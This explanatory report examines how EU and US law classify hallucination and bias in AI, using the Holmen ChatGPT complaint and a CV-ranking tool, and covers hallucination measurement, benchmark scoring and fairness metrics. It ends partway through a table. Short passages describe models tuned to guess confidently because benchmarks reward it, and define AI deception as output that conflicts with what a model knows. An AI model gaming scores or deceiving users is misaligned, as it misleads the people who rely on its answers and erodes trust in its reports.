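# Hallucination and Bias as Systemic Risks: How Regulators Classify Two Failures of Deployed AI

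## How laws sort the failures of AI systems

Hallucination and bias are two common failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Hallucination is output that a system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the system should have followed. Bias is a consistent skew in a system's outputs, for instance against one group of people. Laws that bear on both failures apply on different grounds: how capable an AI model is, how many people a service reaches, what an organisation uses a system for, or what happened to one person. Some laws also include a category called systemic risk, roughly a risk to a whole market or society. A single false statement or skewed ranking may fall under several of these laws or none, and this determines who has to act on it.

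### Two cases

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, about himself. The reply falsely stated that he had murdered his children and gone to jail, as Smith (2025) reported in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*. But it also gave the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town, Irish Legal News noted in *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. In March 2025 the privacy campaign group noyb took his case to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, and Holmen demanded that OpenAI be fined.

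The other case concerns hiring and has no named complainant. The European Commission's *Employment*, a guidance page on the EU's AI Act (the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence), describes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring records, scores each candidate, and produces a shortlist, such as a top five. Recruiters can override the tool, but its ranking is a primary input to their decision. The Commission warns that such a tool could put candidates of one gender, or candidates with disabilities, at the bottom of the list or leave them off it. If many employers buy the same tool, a woman who ranks low at one firm will probably rank low at the next, and no recruiter will see more than a small part of the pattern.

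A law that relies on victims to complain depends on their noticing the harm. Holmen could read the false statement on his screen, but a rejected applicant doesn't see the ranking, and even one who did could not tell bias from a fair low score without comparing many candidates.

### Models, systems and services

ChatGPT runs on a language model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, a computer repeatedly hides the next fragment of a text, compares the model's guess with the real fragment and adjusts the values to improve the guess. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. This basic procedure does not check sentences against a record of facts, although many products now add a web search. The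 same fluent paragraph can therefore contain a correct home town and an imaginary murder. A language model can also rank CVs if the software around it supplies each CV with a job description and requests a score.

*Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the AI Act's articles, describes models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, before they become AI systems (copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer can release a model as a download or let other firms reach it over the internet through a programming interface, so one model may be part of many systems. A service is a system in operation and open to users, such as the ChatGPT website. The duties in EU law on online platforms apply at the level of the service.

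The AI Act defines legal roles for the companies along this chain. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A firm that builds a model into a system is a downstream provider, even if the model is its own. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

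In the hiring case, the chain may run from the model's developer to the software firm, then to the employer as deployer, and finally to the applicant, whom the Act would call an affected person. Holmen's chain was much shorter. OpenAI supplied both the model and the system, and Holmen was both the user and the affected person. He was not a deployer because he was asking privately about himself.

A failure can arise at any stage of an AI system's development or use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, recognises that harmful biases can result from what deployers do as well as from what providers build. For example, an employer might load its own skewed hiring records into a tool that had performed equally well across groups in the vendor's tests.

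### Source, event and harm

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, but gives no formula for combining them. A common choice is to multiply them. If a system produces N answers, and each has a probability p of causing a harm of severity s, the expected total harm is N × p × s. A hypothetical chatbot that falsely accuses a real person once in ten million answers is very safe for anyone who asks it one question, but at a hundred million answers a day, it produces an average of ten false accusations daily. The risk per answer and the daily total suggest quite different rules. A probability of failure is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it applies to one answer, one person or a year of operation.

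It also helps to distinguish the source of a risk, the event and the harm. The source is the property or circumstance that makes harm possible, the event is what happens on a particular occasion, and the harm is the damage that follows. In Holmen's case, the source is the model's capacity to generate unsupported statements about real people, and the event is the reply he received. The harm is harder to identify. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes his fear that someone "could read this output and believe it is true", which concerns future readers. In the hiring case, the source may be a pattern the model learned from old recruitment decisions, the event is one low ranking, and the harm is an interview that never takes place.

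The AI Act draws part of this distinction in its definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed results. The list includes death, serious damage to health, and the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. An unlawfully discriminatory ranking could therefore qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

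A recital in the European Union's amending regulation uses "risk" more loosely, listing bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy among the "specific risks inherent to AI systems". Under the Act's own definition, these are sources of risk. Bias has no probability or severity of harm until somebody uses the system for something, and a biased ranking of film recommendations is much less serious than a biased ranking of job applicants. Much of the disagreement over whether hallucination and bias are systemic risks arises because "risk" can mean either the flaw in the model or the harm that results.

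### Four ways to sort a failure

One way laws sort AI failures is by the capability of the model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and firms can build it into many products. The strictest duties fall on models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and its legal category of systemic risk is tied to that group. This approach lets a regulator examine a model before anyone complains, but a small, weak model that made the same false accusation would fall outside the top group, however badly the accusation hurt the person named.

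A law can also sort by reach. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act bases the special attention to them on their reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation followed the appearance of manipulated sexual images on X, so it concerns neither hallucination nor bias. But it shows that a regulator can investigate an AI tool through the platform that carries it.

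Sorting by use draws sharper distinctions, even between systems whose technology may be identical. Under the AI Act, a system that ranks applicants for an employer is high-risk, the label for uses that the Act regulates strictly. A system that analyses the same CV and job advertisement but suggests improvements only to the candidate is not high-risk. The Commission reasons that the candidate starts and controls this second use, outside the selection process. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains, in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines, that an employer cannot avoid the label by adding a human reviewer alone. Holmen's question to a chatbot fits no listed high-risk use.

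The remaining way is to start with the injured person. Noyb's complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires personal data to be accurate. Such a claim doesn't depend on how advanced the model is or how many people use the service, but it does require somebody to have noticed the failure. Holmen noticed because he typed in his own name. The applicant in the hiring case might not notice, because she could apply for fifty jobs, hear nothing and blame her CV.

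These methods overlap, and the EU uses all of them. When a company puts its own model into its own product, the AI Act's duties for models and for systems both apply. For an AI system inside a very large platform, the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act comes first, though the Commission can still enforce the AI Act afterwards.

### What follows from a label

The provider of a general-purpose model bears the duties, and the Commission enforces them through a department called the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it may then request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, and recall as getting back or disabling one that deployers already have. A provider that refuses such a request can be fined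 under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a danger if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at EU level. It can therefore use this last power against hallucination or bias only if that failure can count as a systemic risk.

The high-risk label spreads duties more widely, across both the provider and the employer. The provider must show that its system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The employer must appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to such a system, though this duty does not cover how they ranked.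 If the employer has reason to think that the system endangers people's rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform both the provider and the authorities.

Very large platforms have to assess their risks, reduce them and undergo audits. Under the GDPR, the individual has to file a complaint first, and the penalty can reach 4% of global turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. None of these fines compensates the victim, so Holmen or the rejected applicant would need a separate claim for damages.

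The two cases would also fall under different supervisors. The AI Office alone supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a separate software firm builds the CV tool on somebody else's model, a national authority supervises the tool. National authorities supervise the employers who use it, whoever built it. Staffing may limit the AI Office's supervision. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

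### The AI Act's structure and timetable

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and regulates high-risk systems strictly. It imposes transparency duties on certain other systems, such as chatbots, whose users must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems have no specific obligations. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, because they have no single use that would determine their risk level. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and include the changes of July 2026.

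| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions and general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
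| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

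In December 2026 the Commission can already investigate the provider of the model behind a chatbot, while an employer using a biased CV tool has no high-risk duties under the Act for another year, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. The gap may last longer for some tools, because the European Union's amending regulation exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. A vendor that starts selling a CV tool in the EU before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

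## What counts as a hallucination

ChatGPT's reply about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a hallucination by any definition, because it described murders that never happened. Many other outputs are harder to classify. Researchers use the word for at least two different failures, and two organisations can publish "hallucination rates" for the same model that differ more than tenfold. Anyone writing a rule about hallucination therefore has to specify which failure it covers and how to count it.

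### Errors of fact and errors of faithfulness

An error of fact is a false statement about the world. An error of faithfulness is a statement that departs from a source the system should have followed, such as an article it had to summarise, even if the statement is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even a correct one. Once language models began to answer questions without a document, the word came to cover false statements in general.

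The same answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model a text that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its answer contradicts the source but is factually correct.

Their solution requires every tester to state a standard of truth in advance. The tester chooses a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a conflict policy, which determines which source prevails when sources disagree. The tester then splits the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion when analysts had expected $2.3 billion. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly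 but adds that the company exceeded expectations, so the summary is a hallucination. By the same rule, the reply in Holmen's case is a hallucination even though it names the correct home town.

Liu and colleagues' definition is weak in its treatment of unknown claims. Suppose a model summarises a police report and adds that the suspect had been drinking, which the report doesn't mention. Researchers on summarisation would call this an extrinsic hallucination, one that the source neither supports nor contradicts (an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source). Liu and colleagues would class the claim only as unknown, unless the tester has declared the report complete. But readers of a summary assume that everything in it comes from the original, so for such tasks the broader definition, which counts unsupported statements as well as false ones, seems better.

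### Five hard cases

A true statement can come with an invented citation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT named the right university but the wrong title and year, while DeepSeek and Llama got all three wrong. If a model cited one of these imaginary dissertations to support a true statement about machine learning, the output would be a hallucination because the source does not exist, but a reader who checked only the statement would find nothing wrong. Invented citations have appeared in court filings and scientific papers.

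A model may state a fact that is out of date, such as naming a minister who left office in 2026 when its training data end in 2025. The answer is now wrong, even though the model reproduced its training data correctly, and it would be true with a date attached ("as of early 2025"). If a user uploads an old staff directory and asks who runs a department, the outdated name is faithful to the source. Whether it counts as a hallucination then depends on whether the answer is judged against the directory or against current facts.

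Fiction written on request is not hallucination, because the model doesn't present it as fact. Kalai and colleagues exclude it. Excluding it can leave a serious harm outside the category. A short story in which a real, named man murders his children could hurt him as badly as the reply Holmen received, if somebody passed it on as news.

How a tester marks a contested claim depends largely on its wording. Economists disagree about how far minimum wages reduce employment, so a tester might have to mark a flat statement on either side as unknown. A statement that economists agree is easier to judge, because it is a claim about economists and it is false.

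An answer can mislead by omission without making a false claim. A summary of a drug trial, for example, might report the benefits accurately but leave out the side effects. Checking each claim would find no hallucination, so testers have to measure omissions separately. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, for instance, scored 14 points below its predecessor on a coding benchmark where it more often left out key facts, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis.

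### Confabulation, deception and ordinary error

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word confabulation. Its profile of generative AI risks uses the term for false content that a system presents confidently. The final version, from 2024, also includes responses that depart from the user's input or contradict the system's earlier output, so the term covers errors of both fact and faithfulness. The word comes from medicine, where it describes the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in their memory, without intending to deceive.

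*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses confabulation more narrowly and defines hallucination as confident incorrectness, where "confident" means only that the answer expresses no uncertainty. "I don't know" is therefore not a hallucination, and neither is "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" when the year was 1985. In the paper's audit of 91 research papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered the paper's survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

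To divide hallucinations further, Kim and colleagues repeat the question with different wording, instructions and software settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original mistake a semantic illusion. The name comes from a finding in psychology that people who know Noah built the ark will still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the mistake is a confabulation. The distinction is useful because the correction methods that Kim and colleagues tested worked far better on semantic illusions. Correcting a confabulation probably requires outside information or further training.

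However, their labels describe a model's behaviour across versions of a question, so they are poorly suited to single replies. If every version fails but one of them produces "I don't know", Kim and colleagues label the question as expressed uncertainty, even when the first answer was confident and false. Holmen received one reply, with no sign of doubt in it. It would be odd to stop calling that reply a hallucination because another version of the question, which he never asked, would have produced a more cautious answer. A rule about harm to people should apply to the reply they received.

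Deception differs from hallucination in how the false statement comes about. A system deceives if its output conflicts with information it holds and serves to make somebody believe something false. Hallucination requires neither condition. Both can produce the same words, and both mislead the person who believes them. A false answer does not prove that the model lacked the right information, since Kalai and colleagues cite research in which activity inside a model helped to predict whether its answers were accurate. An investigator would need more than the reply to tell the two apart, perhaps the model's answers under other conditions or measurements of its internal activity.

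The line between hallucination and ordinary error is less clear. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as one kind of error, the plausible falsehood. A misspelt greeting is an error but not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They class this miscount as an intrinsic hallucination because the word was in the question, though many people would just call it a mistake. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones, the misunderstanding falls outside their definition because it can't be detected from the question and answer alone.

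### Why accurate training data still produce errors

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model that imitates a large body of text, and post-training turns that model into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, set out to show that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their proof connects writing valid statements with recognising them.

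Suppose half the statements in a test are valid ones from the training data and half are errors picked at random from a list of E possible errors. A language model can be used to sort them because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is accepted as valid if its probability is above 1/E and rejected otherwise.

This rule can go wrong in two ways. It may accept an error, which means that the model gives that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. Or it may reject valid statements. Suppose it rejects 30% of them. A calibrated model, in the sense that the proof needs, produces statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training data, so about 30% of its own output also lies below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/E and errors greatly outnumber them.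 The rest must be errors. Adding up both kinds of failure gives the result:

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (share of the test misclassified) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The factor of two appears because the valid statements and the errors each make up half of the test.

Birthdays illustrate the formula. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it has never seen. On such dates the examiner can do little better than guess, so it misclassifies about half the test. The formula doubles that error rate to about one, so nearly every date that a calibrated model states for these people will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

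How much hallucination to expect depends on how many facts the training data leave out. Nobody can count those directly, but a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate them. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model might memorise a birthday that appears once, but a large number of such birthdays is a sign that many others never appeared at all.

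The estimate needs a lot of data because the full theorem subtracts an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. For a perfectly calibrated model and a 20% share of birthdays seen once, the guaranteed minimum is roughly 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. The theorem also applies only to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. It doesn't cover spelling, which follows patterns and which base models rarely get wrong.

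This line of theory has not always defined an error as a false statement. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a narrower version of the 2025 result, which did not allow for questions or for "I don't know". In their framework, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is any statement that belongs to the range of documents behind the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper avoids this by assuming that the training data are free of errors. Real training data contain errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate.

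### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks, like many school exams, reward guessing.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, k is zero and the expected score is p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a penalty, answering beats abstaining only if p is greater than k/(1 + k).

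A tester who wants answers only above some level of confidence t can therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). Substituting this for k makes k/(1 + k) equal to t, so answering raises the expected score exactly when the model's confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%, although the paper misprints the 75% penalty as 2.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. A model that always guessed when unsure would outscore an otherwise identical model that answered "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues recommend that the instructions of these established benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others.

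The algebra shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the hallucination in real products comes from scoring. The paper reports no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and measured the effect. Some testers have changed their methods anyway. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same criticism of existing tests when it launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark whose main score deducts a point for each wrong answer. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark now counts for 10% of its overall ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate counts for another 5%.

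### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers and journalists have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. Their case rests partly on the proof about calibrated models and partly on a trade-off that Kalai and colleagues describe from earlier theoretical work. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Some questions are also too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time, such as what an encrypted message says.

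Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it has only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The program is badly calibrated in the proof's sense, since its output does not resemble ordinary text, but a finished product does not have to imitate its training data. Even when a message is undecipherable, a model can validly answer that it cannot read it.

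A useful model has to abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer the others, which is difficult. The benchmark *PhantomBench* (2026) contains questions about concepts that don't exist. Six models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what such a concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. So the models sometimes explained a concept that they could recognise as invented when asked directly. Models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

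*KGHaluBench* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. But Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on fewer than 3%. Abstaining roughly halved hallucinations without reducing correct descriptions. Other models abstained much more often, including GPT-oss-20B, which declined to answer 55.93% of the questions.

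A provider therefore can't fairly claim that hallucination is unavoidable, though it can argue that each further reduction may also eliminate some correct answers. That argument is about how much error to accept for a given use.

### One set of answers, three rates

Any comparison of models depends on the number by which the tester divides the wrong answers. Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions.

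| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 6% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 20% |

By the last measure, Model A is three times as bad as Model B, even though it gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses k points, A scores 90 − 6k and B scores 50 − 10k, so A scores higher however large the penalty is.

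Each of the three rates is valid for a different purpose. The share of all questions is useful for estimating how many false statements a service produces in a day. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of answers given. The share of questions not answered correctly describes what a model does when it fails to find the right answer, and it can be high even for a model that seldom fails.

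### Current rates

AA-Omniscience uses the last of these denominators. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. According to Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, the questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and are hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. The models have no web search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another AI model marks the answers. The first version had 6,000 questions. The current one, from October 2026, has 3,000, after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

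In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The test questions are hard, and each rate covers only the ones the model failed to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of those, and abstained or was partly right on the rest.

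The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For some models, readers can use this score to work out what share of all questions the model got wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Firm's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
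| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Anthropic's two models show the same reversal as the hypothetical example. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but it gave fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. Choosing between Fable and Gemini 4 Argon involves a trade-off, because Argon was almost never wrong but failed to give a fully correct answer to about half the questions. On these figures, Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. That could easily be true for a doctor checking a dose, but probably isn't for someone preparing for a quiz.

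Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the company first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis puts the same model's rate at 50%. Such different rates must come from different questions, different denominators or both. A legal limit of, say, 5% would therefore be meaningless unless the law specified which questions and denominator to use.

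The firm's hallucination rate also does not fall steadily as models become more capable. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark but one of the higher hallucination rates, while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's general ability did not reliably predict a low rate. The AI Act sorts models by capability, which fits this measure poorly because the most capable models do not consistently have the lowest or highest rates.

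## What counts as bias

Bias has even more meanings than hallucination. By bias, statisticians mean an error that is consistently in one direction, discrimination lawyers mean unequal treatment that the law forbids, and politicians usually mean a slant towards their opponents. An output can be biased in one of these senses but not the others. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) points out that the AI Act requires providers of some systems to look for bias but never defines the word.

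### A tilt, a legal wrong and a slant

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is statistically biased, whereas one that reads two kilograms too high or too low at random is inaccurate but unbiased. Similarly, a tool that estimates salaries has a statistical bias if its estimates for women are 5% too low on average. The European Commission definition that Meding borrows adds a moral condition. It covers only errors that "create unfair outcomes", such as favouring one arbitrary group of users, so anyone who applies it must first decide what is unfair.

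Discrimination in the legal sense requires a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, and an area of life that the law covers, such as work or housing. A CV tool that ranks applicants with long surnames lower is arbitrary but probably lawful, unless long surnames are more common in one ethnic group. Conversely, an employer who rejects one woman because she is a woman breaks the law, even if the firm never does it again and its records show no overall bias against women.

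Political bias is a slant for or against a party or an ideology. A chatbot might summarise one party's tax plans more favourably than another's. Its users don't lose a job or loan as a result, and there is often no true value to measure the slant against, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about what is neutral. The political and legal senses of bias can overlap in the EU, whose Charter of Fundamental Rights lists political opinion as a protected ground.

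### Discrimination in EU and US law

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

| | EU law | US employment law |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic | Direct discrimination, with or without intent | Disparate treatment, which generally requires intent |
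| Applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage | Indirect discrimination, unless the rule is an appropriate means to a legitimate aim | Disparate impact, unless the rule is job-related and a business necessity |

A CV tool that subtracts points because an applicant is a woman discriminates directly. If it subtracts points for gaps in employment, which are more common among women, the discrimination is at most indirect, and the employer may try to justify the rule. Proxies make the two kinds hard to distinguish. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had no field for sex, but the word gave much the same information. The distinction matters because EU law allows very few justifications for direct discrimination on grounds of sex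 or ethnic origin.

A model has no intentions in the legal sense, so an American applicant who alleges disparate treatment has to show that the employer or vendor meant to take her sex into account. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The US Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971 in a case against Duke Power, which required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them did well. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, but the employment statute still contains the rule, so rejected applicants can sue.

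Both systems have trouble with people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. For example, a tool might assess 400 applicants, 100 from each of four groups, and shortlist 40 younger women, 20 older women, 20 younger men and 40 older men. Separate checks for sex and age would find no disparity, because 30% of women, men, younger applicants and older applicants are shortlisted. But older women are shortlisted half as often as older men. Lawyers call this intersectional discrimination, and according to Meding it is still unclear whether the European Court of Justice recognises it as a separate form of discrimination.

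### Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayals

The examples so far concern what researchers call allocative harm, where people lose something such as a job interview or a loan. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu) describes representational harm as an unfair or distorted portrayal of a group. If a chatbot writes a hundred crime stories and gives most of the criminals Arabic names, no particular person can show a loss, and discrimination law will rarely apply because it deals mainly with jobs, housing and services. The stories may still affect how readers treat their neighbours, but that effect is much harder to prove than a rejected application.

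There is also no agreed standard for portrayals. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that draws only female nurses exaggerates the imbalance, while one that draws equal numbers of men and women misrepresents the profession as it is. Some people would still choose equal numbers because they might encourage more boys to become nurses, but others would call that propaganda.

### Systemic bias is not systemic risk

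NIST's 2022 guidance divides the causes of bias in AI into statistical, human and systemic. NIST uses "systemic bias" to mean bias embedded in institutions' procedures and practices, which can favour some groups even if nobody involved is prejudiced. For instance, a firm that recruits mainly through its employees' friends will tend to hire people like those it already has, and a model trained on the firm's hiring records may repeat the pattern.

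NIST's term "systemic bias" describes where a bias comes from, while systemic risk concerns how far the damage could spread. Either can exist without the other. If one small firm trains a hiring tool on its own skewed records, the bias is systemic but poses no danger to the labour market. Conversely, a programming fault in a popular CV-screening program could make it discard every CV with accented letters. Thousands of employers could then turn away the same people, even though the fault didn't come from any institution's history.

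### Why one fairness number is not enough

Setting a numerical limit on bias would not necessarily let a regulator avoid these arguments. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness metrics, which compare a system's results across groups, and some of them are mathematically incompatible. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the best-known demonstration in 2017, after a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. The program's maker replied, also correctly, that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

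Chouldechova's formula shows why. Suppose a bank's model flags loan applicants who it predicts will default. For any one group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
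- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model flags by mistake.

The formula follows just from counting people. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the two gives mistaken flags as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share of reliable borrowers, gives the false positive rate.

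Suppose the model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of Group A would default and only a fifth of Group B would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

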